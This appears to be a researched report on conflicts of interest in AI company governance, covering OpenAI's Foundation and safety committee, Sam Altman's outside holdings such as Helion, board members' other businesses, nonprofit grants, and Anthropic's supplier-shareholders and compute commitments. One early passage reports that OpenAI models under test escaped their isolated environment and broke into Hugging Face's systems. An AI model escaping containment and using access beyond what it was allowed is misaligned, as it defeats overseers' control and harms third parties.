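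It is therefore unclear whether a model can be released if the committee does nothing. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) describes the committee as having the final say on new models, and the "effective approval right" in the memorandum could mean that a model has to wait for its consent. Under the framework, however, management can go ahead unless the committee objects. The unpublished contract should settle the question. Kolter's reference to a final review suggests that the committee at least examines some models before release.

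Some dangers also arise long before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. The committee has authority over models' development as well as their release, so it could have demanded stronger safeguards if it had known about the problem. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee before the attack. It has said the committee will oversee the investigation, and California's attorney general is also investigating, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

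A committee of part-time directors will struggle to find such problems by itself. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. As of September, the Foundation had not appointed a chief executive. At the Musk trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

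The Foundation has the means to change this. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to lend the Foundation employees and resources for free, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. But borrowed employees might own company shares and would eventually return to their old managers, so the Foundation's own hires would make better investigators.

### The argument over the structure

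When OpenAI announced the plan for the Foundation's stake, it argued that the nonprofit would prosper along with the company, and that the new structure would let it raise the capital its mission requires. It defends the shared directors as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". That argument has some merit, because directors who sit on both boards learn about the company's plans early, and a separate board might hear of them too late to object. But an overseer can get much of that information without a vote on the company's board, as Kolter can through his right to attend meetings and receive documents.

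Ellen Aprill's criticism about shared directors is relatively mild, since she thinks the settlement improved on earlier proposals. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, and Kolter's testimony has since provided two small examples, both of them delays. Lévesque argues that all the leading AI companies ultimately put financial interest first when it conflicts with such values. The two delays may be exceptions, if they cost OpenAI anything.

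The *OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar quoted in Fortune, sees this as a sign that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safe products. The change may reflect the company's priorities, but it did not weaken the directors' duties. The memorandum preserves the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice says that mission includes developing the technology safely.

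The criticism of the shared boards is much stronger. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (Route Fifty, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not reply when CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, asked for details of how it might protect the Foundation's independence. The memorandum's remedy is yearly training, in which the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers teach shared directors their duties to each board. This can remind directors which board they are serving, but the Foundation would still lack a majority whose only duty is to the Foundation.

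The Foundation could create such a majority without anyone's permission by taking some of its directors off the company's board. It could also hire staff for the committee and sell some of its shares. But nine of the eleven people who would vote on these changes sit on both boards.

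## Personal investments, affiliated funds and grants

Sam Altman sits on both OpenAI boards, but nearly all his money is outside the company. In September 2026, almost a year after the restructuring, he told Vanity Fair that he held no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, adds that he now regrets not taking shares.

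His other investments became public mainly because Elon Musk sued him. At the trial in May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The table covers five of the nine companies, using figures from Reuters and from GeekWire, which also reported on the hearing.

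| Company | Business | Altman's stake, end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.65 billion | Agreements on future power |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million | Commercial deal |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Commercial deal |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
| Reddit | Social media | Sold (over $600 million when it listed in 2024) | $200 million data deal |

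The size of a contract is a poor guide to the size of the conflict of interest. OpenAI has a $10 billion deal with Cerebras, but Altman's stake in Cerebras is tiny by his standards. Helion has never supplied OpenAI with electricity, but his stake in it makes up about 40% of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion.

### Helion

Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant. It has no revenue, and no company has yet shown that fusion power is commercially viable. Altman first invested in 2015, chaired the board for years and invested another $375 million in 2021. He testified that he owns roughly a third of the company, and that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI and Helion signed a first agreement on future power in 2024.

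Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarises an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report that relied largely on unnamed people, so the evidence for what came next is weaker. According to the report, Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a funding round that Helion expected to reach $1 billion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation, although the company was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its technical commitments. OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted the technology. Some stayed out of the internal chat channel about the proposal because they worried that their messages would become evidence in a lawsuit.

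OpenAI declined to invest in Helion but obtained the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from it by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reports that the terms under discussion would have guaranteed OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's output. If 50 gigawatts were 12.5% of that output, Helion would have to go from producing nothing to producing 400 gigawatts in 2035.

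A right to buy commits OpenAI to little, but it is useful to Helion, which has cited the contract to prospective investors. In June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Fusion power startup Helion valued at $15.5B in $465M funding round*), nearly three times the earlier figure of $5.4 billion. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a very hostile Chinese summary of later reporting by the Journal, puts Altman's stake after the round at $4.1 billion or more.

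Altman responded that he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024 and did not sign the agreement. He testified that he knew of a further agreement in March 2026 but was not familiar with its details. He left Helion's board that month because OpenAI and Helion were exploring work together "at significant scale", but he kept a financial interest, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he had recused himself from a potential deal.

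### Why these holdings matter to someone with no OpenAI shares

If OpenAI had invested $500 million in Helion at the $35 billion valuation, Altman's stake, about 31% of Helion at its earlier valuation, would have risen on paper from $1.65 billion to more than $10 billion. If Helion had then failed, OpenAI would have lost its $500 million, and Altman would have borne almost none of that loss. He would also have lost his own Helion shares, but he already faced that risk before OpenAI invested.

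Owning part of OpenAI would hardly have reduced Altman's conflict of interest over Helion. With a 5% stake, his share of OpenAI's loss would have been $25 million, against a possible paper gain of more than $8 billion. Altman told Vanity Fair that having no equity had become a "big trust-destroying thing" and that he wishes he had taken the stock. Owning it might have made his motives easier to understand, but a 5% stake was worth about $43 billion at the March 2026 valuation and would have given him a very large personal interest in every release.

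The connection with safety is less direct and has to be inferred. Helion's prospects improve if OpenAI needs much more electricity, which gives Altman a reason to favour rapid expansion. He testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and he or someone he designates decides whether to release a model if the safety committee does not step in. But delaying one model by two months would barely affect how much power OpenAI wants in 2035. No one has produced evidence that an outside holding changed a safety decision. The Helion affair is much better evidence of how well OpenAI's board manages its chief executive's conflicts of interest.

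### What recusal covered

When Molo asked Altman what his recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." That leaves out much of what makes a deal happen, such as suggesting it and assuring the board that the other company is sound.

Altman took part in negotiating the Reddit deal, which Molo called an "obvious conflict". Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board wanted him there because he had the most context. He said that other people were in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. He called this a "standard corporate recusal", but he stayed in the discussion and left only the decision to others.

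This may be enough for Delaware law, which protects a conflicted deal if disinterested directors approve it in good faith and know the material facts. But OpenAI's directors may not have known those facts. The Journal reported that some directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023 thought they had too little information about his start-up investments to judge how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The board formed after his return set up an audit committee to review such conflicts but did not publish the details. In a letter of May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for the audit committee's documents and for every conflict-of-interest policy since 2015. Ten Republican state attorneys general also asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings before the company lists its shares.

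OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 states that the nonprofit's directors and officers fill in a conflicts form every year, and that an audit committee of independent directors only oversees the policy. The nonprofit also answered "no" to a question about business with insiders or companies they control, in the year of the Reddit deal and the first Helion agreement. That answer can still be correct because the question covers only the nonprofit's own transactions, but it doesn't disclose either deal.

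A recusal at OpenAI also cannot cover deals between other companies. The Journal reported that Altman asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. An investor in that position has a reason to please Altman, and OpenAI's directors would have no transaction to approve. Any influence this had on SoftBank can only be inferred. Its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff.

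In the summer of 2025 Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake, the Journal reported. His husband had invested in Stoke through Altman's family office. People close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. In January 2026 OpenAI also announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a start-up developing links between brains and computers that Altman helped found. He sits on its board but holds no equity, so he is tied to it by loyalty and reputation.

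Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has financial links to both Altman and the company. He testified that his OpenAI stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He also holds a percentage of Altman's family fund and stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed, according to the House committee's letter. Brockman is no longer a director, but he is still an executive, and because his wealth partly depends on Altman's investments, he has a financial reason not to question them.

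### The OpenAI Startup Fund

A venture capital fund usually has limited partners, who supply most of the money, and a general partner, who controls the fund and chooses its investments. OpenAI promoted its Startup Fund, launched in 2021, like a corporate investment arm, but Altman legally owned and controlled it. NDTV reports that the fund's $175 million came from OpenAI's partners, including Microsoft, and that OpenAI itself invested nothing. The fund backed companies such as Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and the coding company Cursor. It had more than $325 million in gross assets by the time Altman gave up control, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*.

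An SEC filing dated March 29, 2024 shows that Sam Altman no longer owned or controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund, Reuters reported in *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). Control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021. The original structure had lasted more than two years. OpenAI said it was temporary and "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", according to Quartz.

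Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, said publicly in May 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the fund. Her statement is one participant's account. The fund's existence was publicly known, so directors could easily have known about it without knowing who owned it. OpenAI's explanation addresses whether Altman profited, not whether he informed the board.

If OpenAI is right that Altman had no financial interest in the fund, the problem was his control over it. He chose which start-ups received money under OpenAI's name while personally owning shares in many start-ups. There is no evidence that he used the fund to help those companies. His legal ownership might also have let him keep control of the fund after losing his job, which would have made him harder to dismiss.

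Altman also raised money for a venture fund of his own. Mathews (2023), in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan*, reported that the university had put $75 million into the new fund earlier that year. A fund manager normally has a duty to try to grow outside investors' money, and this could conflict with Altman's duties to OpenAI if the fund invested in OpenAI's suppliers or customers.

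### Directors with other businesses

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, dealt with his conflict of interest by resigning from OpenAI's board in March 2023. Meyer reports that he left because he wanted to invest in companies that used OpenAI's technology. His announcement also mentioned Inflection AI, which he had co-founded in 2022 and which was developing language models that competed with OpenAI's. Hoffman had therefore overseen one lab while helping to start another, at least for a few months.

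Resigning removed Hoffman's conflict at OpenAI but not at Microsoft. He stayed on Microsoft's board while its AI assistants competed with Inflection's, and did not comment when Fortune asked about it. Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist, told Meyer that "you cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit." One reason recusal may not be enough, according to Douglas Chia, is that the director still learns confidential information about both businesses.

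Adam D'Angelo stayed on OpenAI's board while running Quora, whose product Poe gives people access to chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI. Poe depends on OpenAI's models and also competes with ChatGPT for users. Altman defended him in November 2023, writing that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave. That account is reassuring, but it comes from the person D'Angelo was supposed to oversee. The potential conflict matters more now that D'Angelo sits on the Safety and Security Committee. The direction of any bias is hard to predict, because a better OpenAI model could make Poe more useful or draw its users to ChatGPT.

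Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, also runs Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service. Sierra needs capable language models, which OpenAI sells, and OpenAI also sells businesses tools for building their own agents, so it could be both a supplier to Sierra and a competitor. Taylor's position at Sierra is documented, but the conflict is an inference from what the two companies do. OpenAI counts Taylor as an independent director. The public cannot see how much Sierra pays OpenAI, if anything, or which decisions Taylor has recused himself from.

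Adebayo Ogunlesi heads Global Infrastructure Partners, which invests in energy and data centres, so his business could gain from the expansion of AI in general. David Vélez and Robin Vince run banks that are OpenAI customers. Of the outside directors, Taylor and D'Angelo seem to have the most awkward ties, because what OpenAI releases and when could help or hurt the companies they run.

The nonprofit counted eight of its nine directors as independent in 2024, which must mean everyone except Altman. One of the eight, Fidji Simo, became a senior OpenAI executive in August 2025. As with Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management, there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected her decisions as a director, but no one could have known from her classification as independent that she would take one.

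The tax return also shows that related organisations on the commercial side, rather than the nonprofit itself, paid the outside directors. Taylor, D'Angelo and Sue Desmond-Hellmann each received $140,000 in 2024, and Zico Kolter, who joined during the year, received $53,494. These sums are ordinary for directors and probably unimportant to people as wealthy as Taylor, but they could be a significant part of an academic's income.

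### Grants from OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024. About $4.9 million went to research on aligning very capable AI systems, nearly all of it at universities. The largest of these grants, $950,000 each, went to the University of California, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University, where Kolter heads the machine learning department.

The Carnegie Mellon grant and Kolter's post there are documented, but there is no evidence that he or his department received the money, or that he had any part in awarding it. The nonprofit reported no grants to its directors or to organisations they control, which is consistent with the Carnegie Mellon grant because Kolter does not control the university. Harvard received $518,000 in the same year, when the Harvard economist Lawrence Summers was a director of the nonprofit. It is implausible that a grant for alignment research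 influenced an economist at such a rich university. The Carnegie Mellon grant deserves a little more attention because its subject is Kolter's own field.

Some of the money went to organisations that help to test AI. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit that has produced well-known tests of AI models, received $333,333. EleutherAI, which maintains widely used software for testing language models, received $250,000. The AI Safety Fund, which supports independent safety research, received $1 million. These grants show that people who develop ways of judging AI models sometimes depend on money from the companies whose models they judge, but not that OpenAI paid an outside evaluator to approve a particular model.

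Refusing such money would also do harm, because safety research needs funding, and a researcher with an OpenAI grant may find a flaw in OpenAI's models that nobody else would have had the resources to look for. The concern grows with the amounts. The Foundation planned to give away at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, roughly 130 times its total for 2024. If much of that went to AI safety, many of the people qualified to sit on a safety committee or test a model might have received a grant from the Foundation or be hoping for one, which could influence what its critics say even if the Foundation never asked them for anything.

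### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledge

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could be larger still. The company has pledged at least 5% of its stock, and 5% would be worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation from its last private funding round. Anthropic says the fund's structure "increases the stake as the company grows". The $48 billion figure comes from *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an article on the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, which also found that the October announcement did not set out how the fund would be governed.

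Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, as Ortutay and Fortune (2026) both report. Daniela Amodei told Fortune that the founders believe philanthropy is part of how the company should be run. The pledge greatly reduces their personal gain from a risky release, but they would still have reasons to want a high share price. For example, a founder with $10 billion in shares would keep $2 billion. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, the founder would lose $200 million and the causes he or she cares about would lose $800 million. Someone who gives to good causes may find the second loss harder to accept.

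Anthropic already makes some smaller gifts. Through its Claude Corps fellowship programme, it has committed to give at least 400 nonprofits $10,000 each and free use of Claude. Grants of that size are unlikely to sway a large organisation, though the free service may win Anthropic future customers.

Several of Anthropic's trustees come from organisations that could plausibly apply for larger grants, such as Shah's health charity, Fontaine's think tank and Stubbs's university. Zachary Robinson, a former trustee, is chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Anthropic. No grant from the Public Benefit Fund to any of these organisations is documented, so the tie is only a possible one. If the fund did make such a grant, a trustee with no stake in Anthropic might still be afraid to offend the company.

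Anthropic could prevent most of the problem before the fund makes its first large grant. People with no role at the company could choose the recipients, and the fund could refuse applications from any organisation that a serving trustee leads. Refusing those applications might cost a good health charity a lot of money, in which case its leader could resign as a trustee.

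## Compute contracts and suppliers that are also shareholders

A supplier can gain influence over an AI company without a board seat by buying its shares or lending it money, while the company signs long contracts for the supplier's chips or data centres. The supplier gains from the company's growth through both sales and the value of its investment, and the company relies on the supplier for computing power and capital. An overseer considering whether to hold back a model knows that the company must still pay its suppliers, and that some of them are also shareholders.

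### Amazon and Anthropic, step by step

The clearest example is Amazon's relationship with Anthropic, which Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, traces through the company's filing.

1. Under agreements that date back to 2023 and 2024, Amazon lent Anthropic money through interest-free notes that convert into shares. Amazon still held $6.2 billion of these notes before Anthropic's listing.
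2. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to using more than $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The filing puts the minimum at $110 billion.
3. In the same month Amazon agreed to buy about $5 billion of non-voting preferred shares and offered up to $15 billion more. It releases that money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity.
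4. By September 30, Amazon valued its investment at $238.7 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*.
5. In November Anthropic listed at $83 a share. At that price, Amazon's shares and remaining notes were worth about $289 billion.

This deal is only partly a case of the same money going round in a circle, which is what sceptics on Wall Street worry about in such deals. The $20 billion that Amazon invested or offered in April would cover less than a fifth of Anthropic's minimum cloud bill, so most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

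The investment has also become more important to Amazon than the contract. A 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of Amazon's stake by about $29 billion, while the contract's minimum payments average $11 billion a year. Like any large owner, Amazon has good reason to want Anthropic to avoid both a disaster that would ruin the company and a long delay that would let a competitor take its customers.

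### What Anthropic's other suppliers own and lend

Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that seven companies bought $26 billion of its stock in a private sale alongside the listing. The table lists the amount each paid, taken from *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), and the main contracts and financing offers. The figure for Google's contract comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

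| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Stock bought in November 2026 | Further financing on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | None | Up to $15 billion |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | $10 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | $1 billion | None reported |
| Broadcom | About $125.2 billion in rent over five years | $1 billion | Up to $42 billion, for rent only |
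| AMD | Not reported | $2.5 billion | Up to $2.5 billion |
| Nvidia | Supplies chips through cloud companies | $10 billion | None reported |

The other two buyers were the memory chip maker Micron, which paid $1 billion, and a subsidiary of the chip manufacturer TSMC, which paid $500 million.

Google and AMD had already offered some of this money. Zinner explains that Google's $10 billion purchase used up half of an earlier offer of up to $20 billion. AMD's purchase counted towards its promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. This was an improvement for Anthropic's overseers, because the company now has $12.5 billion in cash that it would otherwise have received only by meeting conditions.

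All seven buyers received Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but almost never carry a vote. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, also without votes. Anthropic says Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when a supplier sells them to an unrelated buyer. A supplier that is unhappy with the company can sell its shares, but it can't vote against a director.

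The rules on disclosing related-party transactions count only voting shares, so they don't cover Amazon or Google, which hold non-voting stock. As Cape Fear Advisors point out, Anthropic's largest business relationships therefore fall outside the parts of the prospectus meant for such ties. The prospectus describes them elsewhere, but the suppliers' own filings are less informative. Google's parent, Alphabet, mentions a large commitment to "a private company" without naming Anthropic.

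Broadcom has the most complicated position. It designs chips with Google and leases equipment to Anthropic, and it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced another $63 billion to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom agreed to support the equipment's resale value, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). If Anthropic stopped growing, Broadcom could lose a customer, struggle to collect a debt, and have to cover a shortfall on used chips, all at once. Anthropic warned investors of "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

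### Microsoft and Nvidia at OpenAI

Microsoft is both a major supplier and a major shareholder of OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI Group, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If all the money OpenAI raised in March 2026 bought new shares and Microsoft bought none of them, Microsoft's stake fell to about 23%.

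That stake may give Microsoft more formal power than Amazon or Google has at Anthropic. Removing an OpenAI director takes two thirds of the shareholder vote. Microsoft could not have removed a director alone in October 2025, but if its shares vote like everyone else's, the employees and investors who held the other 47% would have needed its votes to remove one whom the Foundation supported.

Microsoft's contracts probably matter more than its votes. In November 2023 it had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it supplied OpenAI's computers and offered to hire its staff. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, which made it easier for OpenAI to use other suppliers. Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The two companies' announcement did not settle whether Microsoft would also have to stop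 offering a model that the Foundation's safety committee had halted.

In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Under such a plan, anything that slowed construction would also slow the investment. The letter was not binding on either company, and Nvidia later invested $30 billion in OpenAI's 2026 funding round.

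### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to about $900 billion. The totals cover different contracts, and some came out before Anthropic had published its own total.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives the lowest figure, "$417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases". According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic signed these deals on December 31, 2025, but that date is hard to reconcile with the rest of the filing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) lists only $50.2 billion of leases waiting to start at the end of 2025, and $54.6 billion of purchase commitments. The $417 billion most likely covers contracts signed after that date.

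Forlini reaches $567 billion by adding the top estimate for another set of Google-designed chips, due between 2028 and 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, starts instead from at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and reaches $750 billion by adding leased chips. That total is almost exactly the sum of the cloud purchases, Broadcom's $125.2 billion lease and the top estimate of $150 billion for the later chips. The total includes $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, but Anthropic can pay less than that by cancelling early.

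Mowshowitz gives a total of roughly $800 billion without itemising it. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, and it later added about $245 billion. These figures add up to about $832 billion, but the categories overlap, so a true total near $800 billion is plausible.

Anthropic later disclosed its own total for purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. It reported $895.4 billion in one filing and raised the figure to $900.9 billion in an amendment on November 10. The amended figure is the best one to use because it comes with a payment schedule, summarised in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

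| Total | What it appears to count |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Computing and infrastructure leases, probably those signed after 2025 |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus chips planned for 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases, Broadcom's lease and the later chips |
| Roughly $800 billion | Purchases and leases, including some signed after June 2026 |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the filing of November 10 |

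### Worked example: a 90-day halt

The $70.7 billion due in the twelve months to September 30, 2027 averages about $17.4 billion for every 90 days. From then until the end of 2030, the average rises to about $28.9 billion. If $417 billion were spread evenly over ten years, 90 days would cost about $10.3 billion.

Anthropic has to pay these bills whether or not it halts anything, so they do not measure the cost of a halt. That cost depends on which activities Anthropic stops.

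If the board delayed the release of one model by 90 days, customers would keep using the existing models and researchers would keep working, so hardly any computing power would go to waste. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $1.7 billion in sales, a tenth of the computing bill for the same period. The loss would be larger if a competitor released a better model in the meantime, because many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. If Anthropic also lost a fifth of its existing revenue, the total would be about $5 billion.

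A halt to all research and training would waste far more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Global Data Center Hub put all spending on computing and infrastructure at $8.9 billion, while Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research alone, so the two figures must cover different things. Serving customers took between a fifth and just over a quarter of the total, depending on which figure is used. If the rest of the capacity stood idle for 90 days, Anthropic would pay about $13 billion to $14 billion for computers it was not using.

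The actual waste would probably be smaller. Anthropic says its customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had available, so it could sell them some of the idle capacity. This would take time, and some training systems might be poorly suited to serving customers.

### Why fixed bills still matter

In principle, an overseer should ignore money that is due regardless of the decision. But fixed bills make a company less able to survive a loss of revenue. If Anthropic paid for computers by the hour, a halt would reduce its costs as well as its sales. With minimum payments, most of the lost revenue comes out of its profits or savings.

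Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. In June 2026 its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion in future payments, a small fraction of $900.9 billion. So even a trustee who owns no shares has to consider whether the company could pay its bills after a long halt.

Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which brought in about $117 billion more. Together, these sums would cover the scheduled payments for roughly two and a half years with no revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. Anthropic could therefore afford a 90-day halt in 2026 or 2027, even if investors hated it.

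Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its compute purchases around a low growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is weaker than expected. That margin could also pay for a safety halt, as long as Anthropic doesn't need it for a fall in demand at the same time. As the yearly compute bill grows, the same margin will cover a shorter halt.

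### Can a supplier punish or block a safety decision?

None of the published contract terms that Zinner, Rijo or Reuters describe gives a supplier a veto over the release of a model, or treats a safety halt as a breach of contract. But several of them could make a halt more expensive:

- Google can defer further financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets. A halt that cut sales could put the remaining $10 billion out of reach.
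- Amazon's $15 billion depends on capacity milestones, so Anthropic would receive it later if a halt slowed the installation of new computers.
- If Anthropic defaults on certain payments or other duties under Broadcom's lease, a large part of the rent can become due at once. Anthropic would also have limited use of the $42 billion of financing just when it most needed it.
- SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, can cancel its contracts on 90 days' notice once their initial periods end in January and March 2027.

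The first two terms are mild, putting at most $25 billion of future financing at risk, about a tenth of the money Anthropic had after the listing. Broadcom's terms are much harsher, but a safety halt would not normally trigger them unless Anthropic also stopped paying rent or failed in some other duty. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also reports a smaller penalty, a rise in the interest rate to 13% on notes issued during a breach. On $10 billion of notes, that would add about $430 million to the debt in the first year.

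SpaceXAI's right to cancel is the easiest to use as a threat, because SpaceXAI can cancel even if Anthropic has done nothing wrong. Musk also controls a competing AI developer. But Anthropic has the same right, and could use it to reduce its bills in a long halt. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, cancelling would save about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic can end its agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, although it can drop any Microsoft capacity that never arrives.

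Outsiders cannot fully check these terms because Anthropic has blacked out large parts of the contracts, including Google's revenue targets and the amounts of capacity that release Amazon's money. They therefore cannot work out how long a halt would have to last before Anthropic missed these thresholds. A supplier's veto over releases would be harder to hide. SEC rules let a company black out only information that is not material to investors, and a veto over its main products would almost certainly be material.

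No published term suspends Anthropic's payments during a safety halt, either. The minimums for Google and Amazon allow certain adjustments and exceptions, but nothing public suggests that a halt is one of them. Future contracts could let Anthropic postpone payments when its board or a regulator stops a model. Suppliers would charge for this, since data-centre developers borrow against a tenant's promise to pay. But even a right to postpone one quarter's payments would make it easier for a director to vote for a halt.

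### How strong is any one supplier's hold?

If one supplier threatened to withdraw, Anthropic could shift some work to the others. It runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini reports that it spent years building software to move work between them. But the shift would be slow, because Anthropic usually has to buy capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it.

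The suppliers also differ in how much they need Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's yearly payments would equal about 39% of Broadcom's revenue, but only about 4% of Alphabet's, 2% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. Broadcom could hardly afford to cut Anthropic off, while the three cloud companies could do without its payments. Anthropic warns that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs first, because they also develop AI models. Amazon's and Google's large shareholdings in Anthropic make that less likely, because harming Anthropic would reduce the value of their investments.

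Having many suppliers does much less to protect a safety decision, because they all want Anthropic to grow. If the board halted a model, Amazon, Google and Broadcom could each urge it to reconsider without threatening it or coordinating. No public evidence shows that a supplier has tried to influence a safety decision at Anthropic, but any such attempt would probably be private.

Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips itself and installs them in data centres that partners run for it. This reduces its reliance on cloud companies that compete with it, but adds years of rent. Some of the related agreements for power and data centres last 20 years, compared with five years for the chip leases.

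## Anthropic's documents: what the Long-Term Benefit Trust can and cannot do

Anthropic's largest suppliers own non-voting shares, so the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the co-founders hold power over its board. Whether the trustees could hold back a model against the co-founders' wishes depends largely on a trust agreement that Anthropic kept private until October 2026.

### The trust's design

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021 and gave it its present form in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest early account of the terms. The three were Anthropic's outside lawyers for the project, so their account is better evidence of what the company intended than of whether the trust would work.

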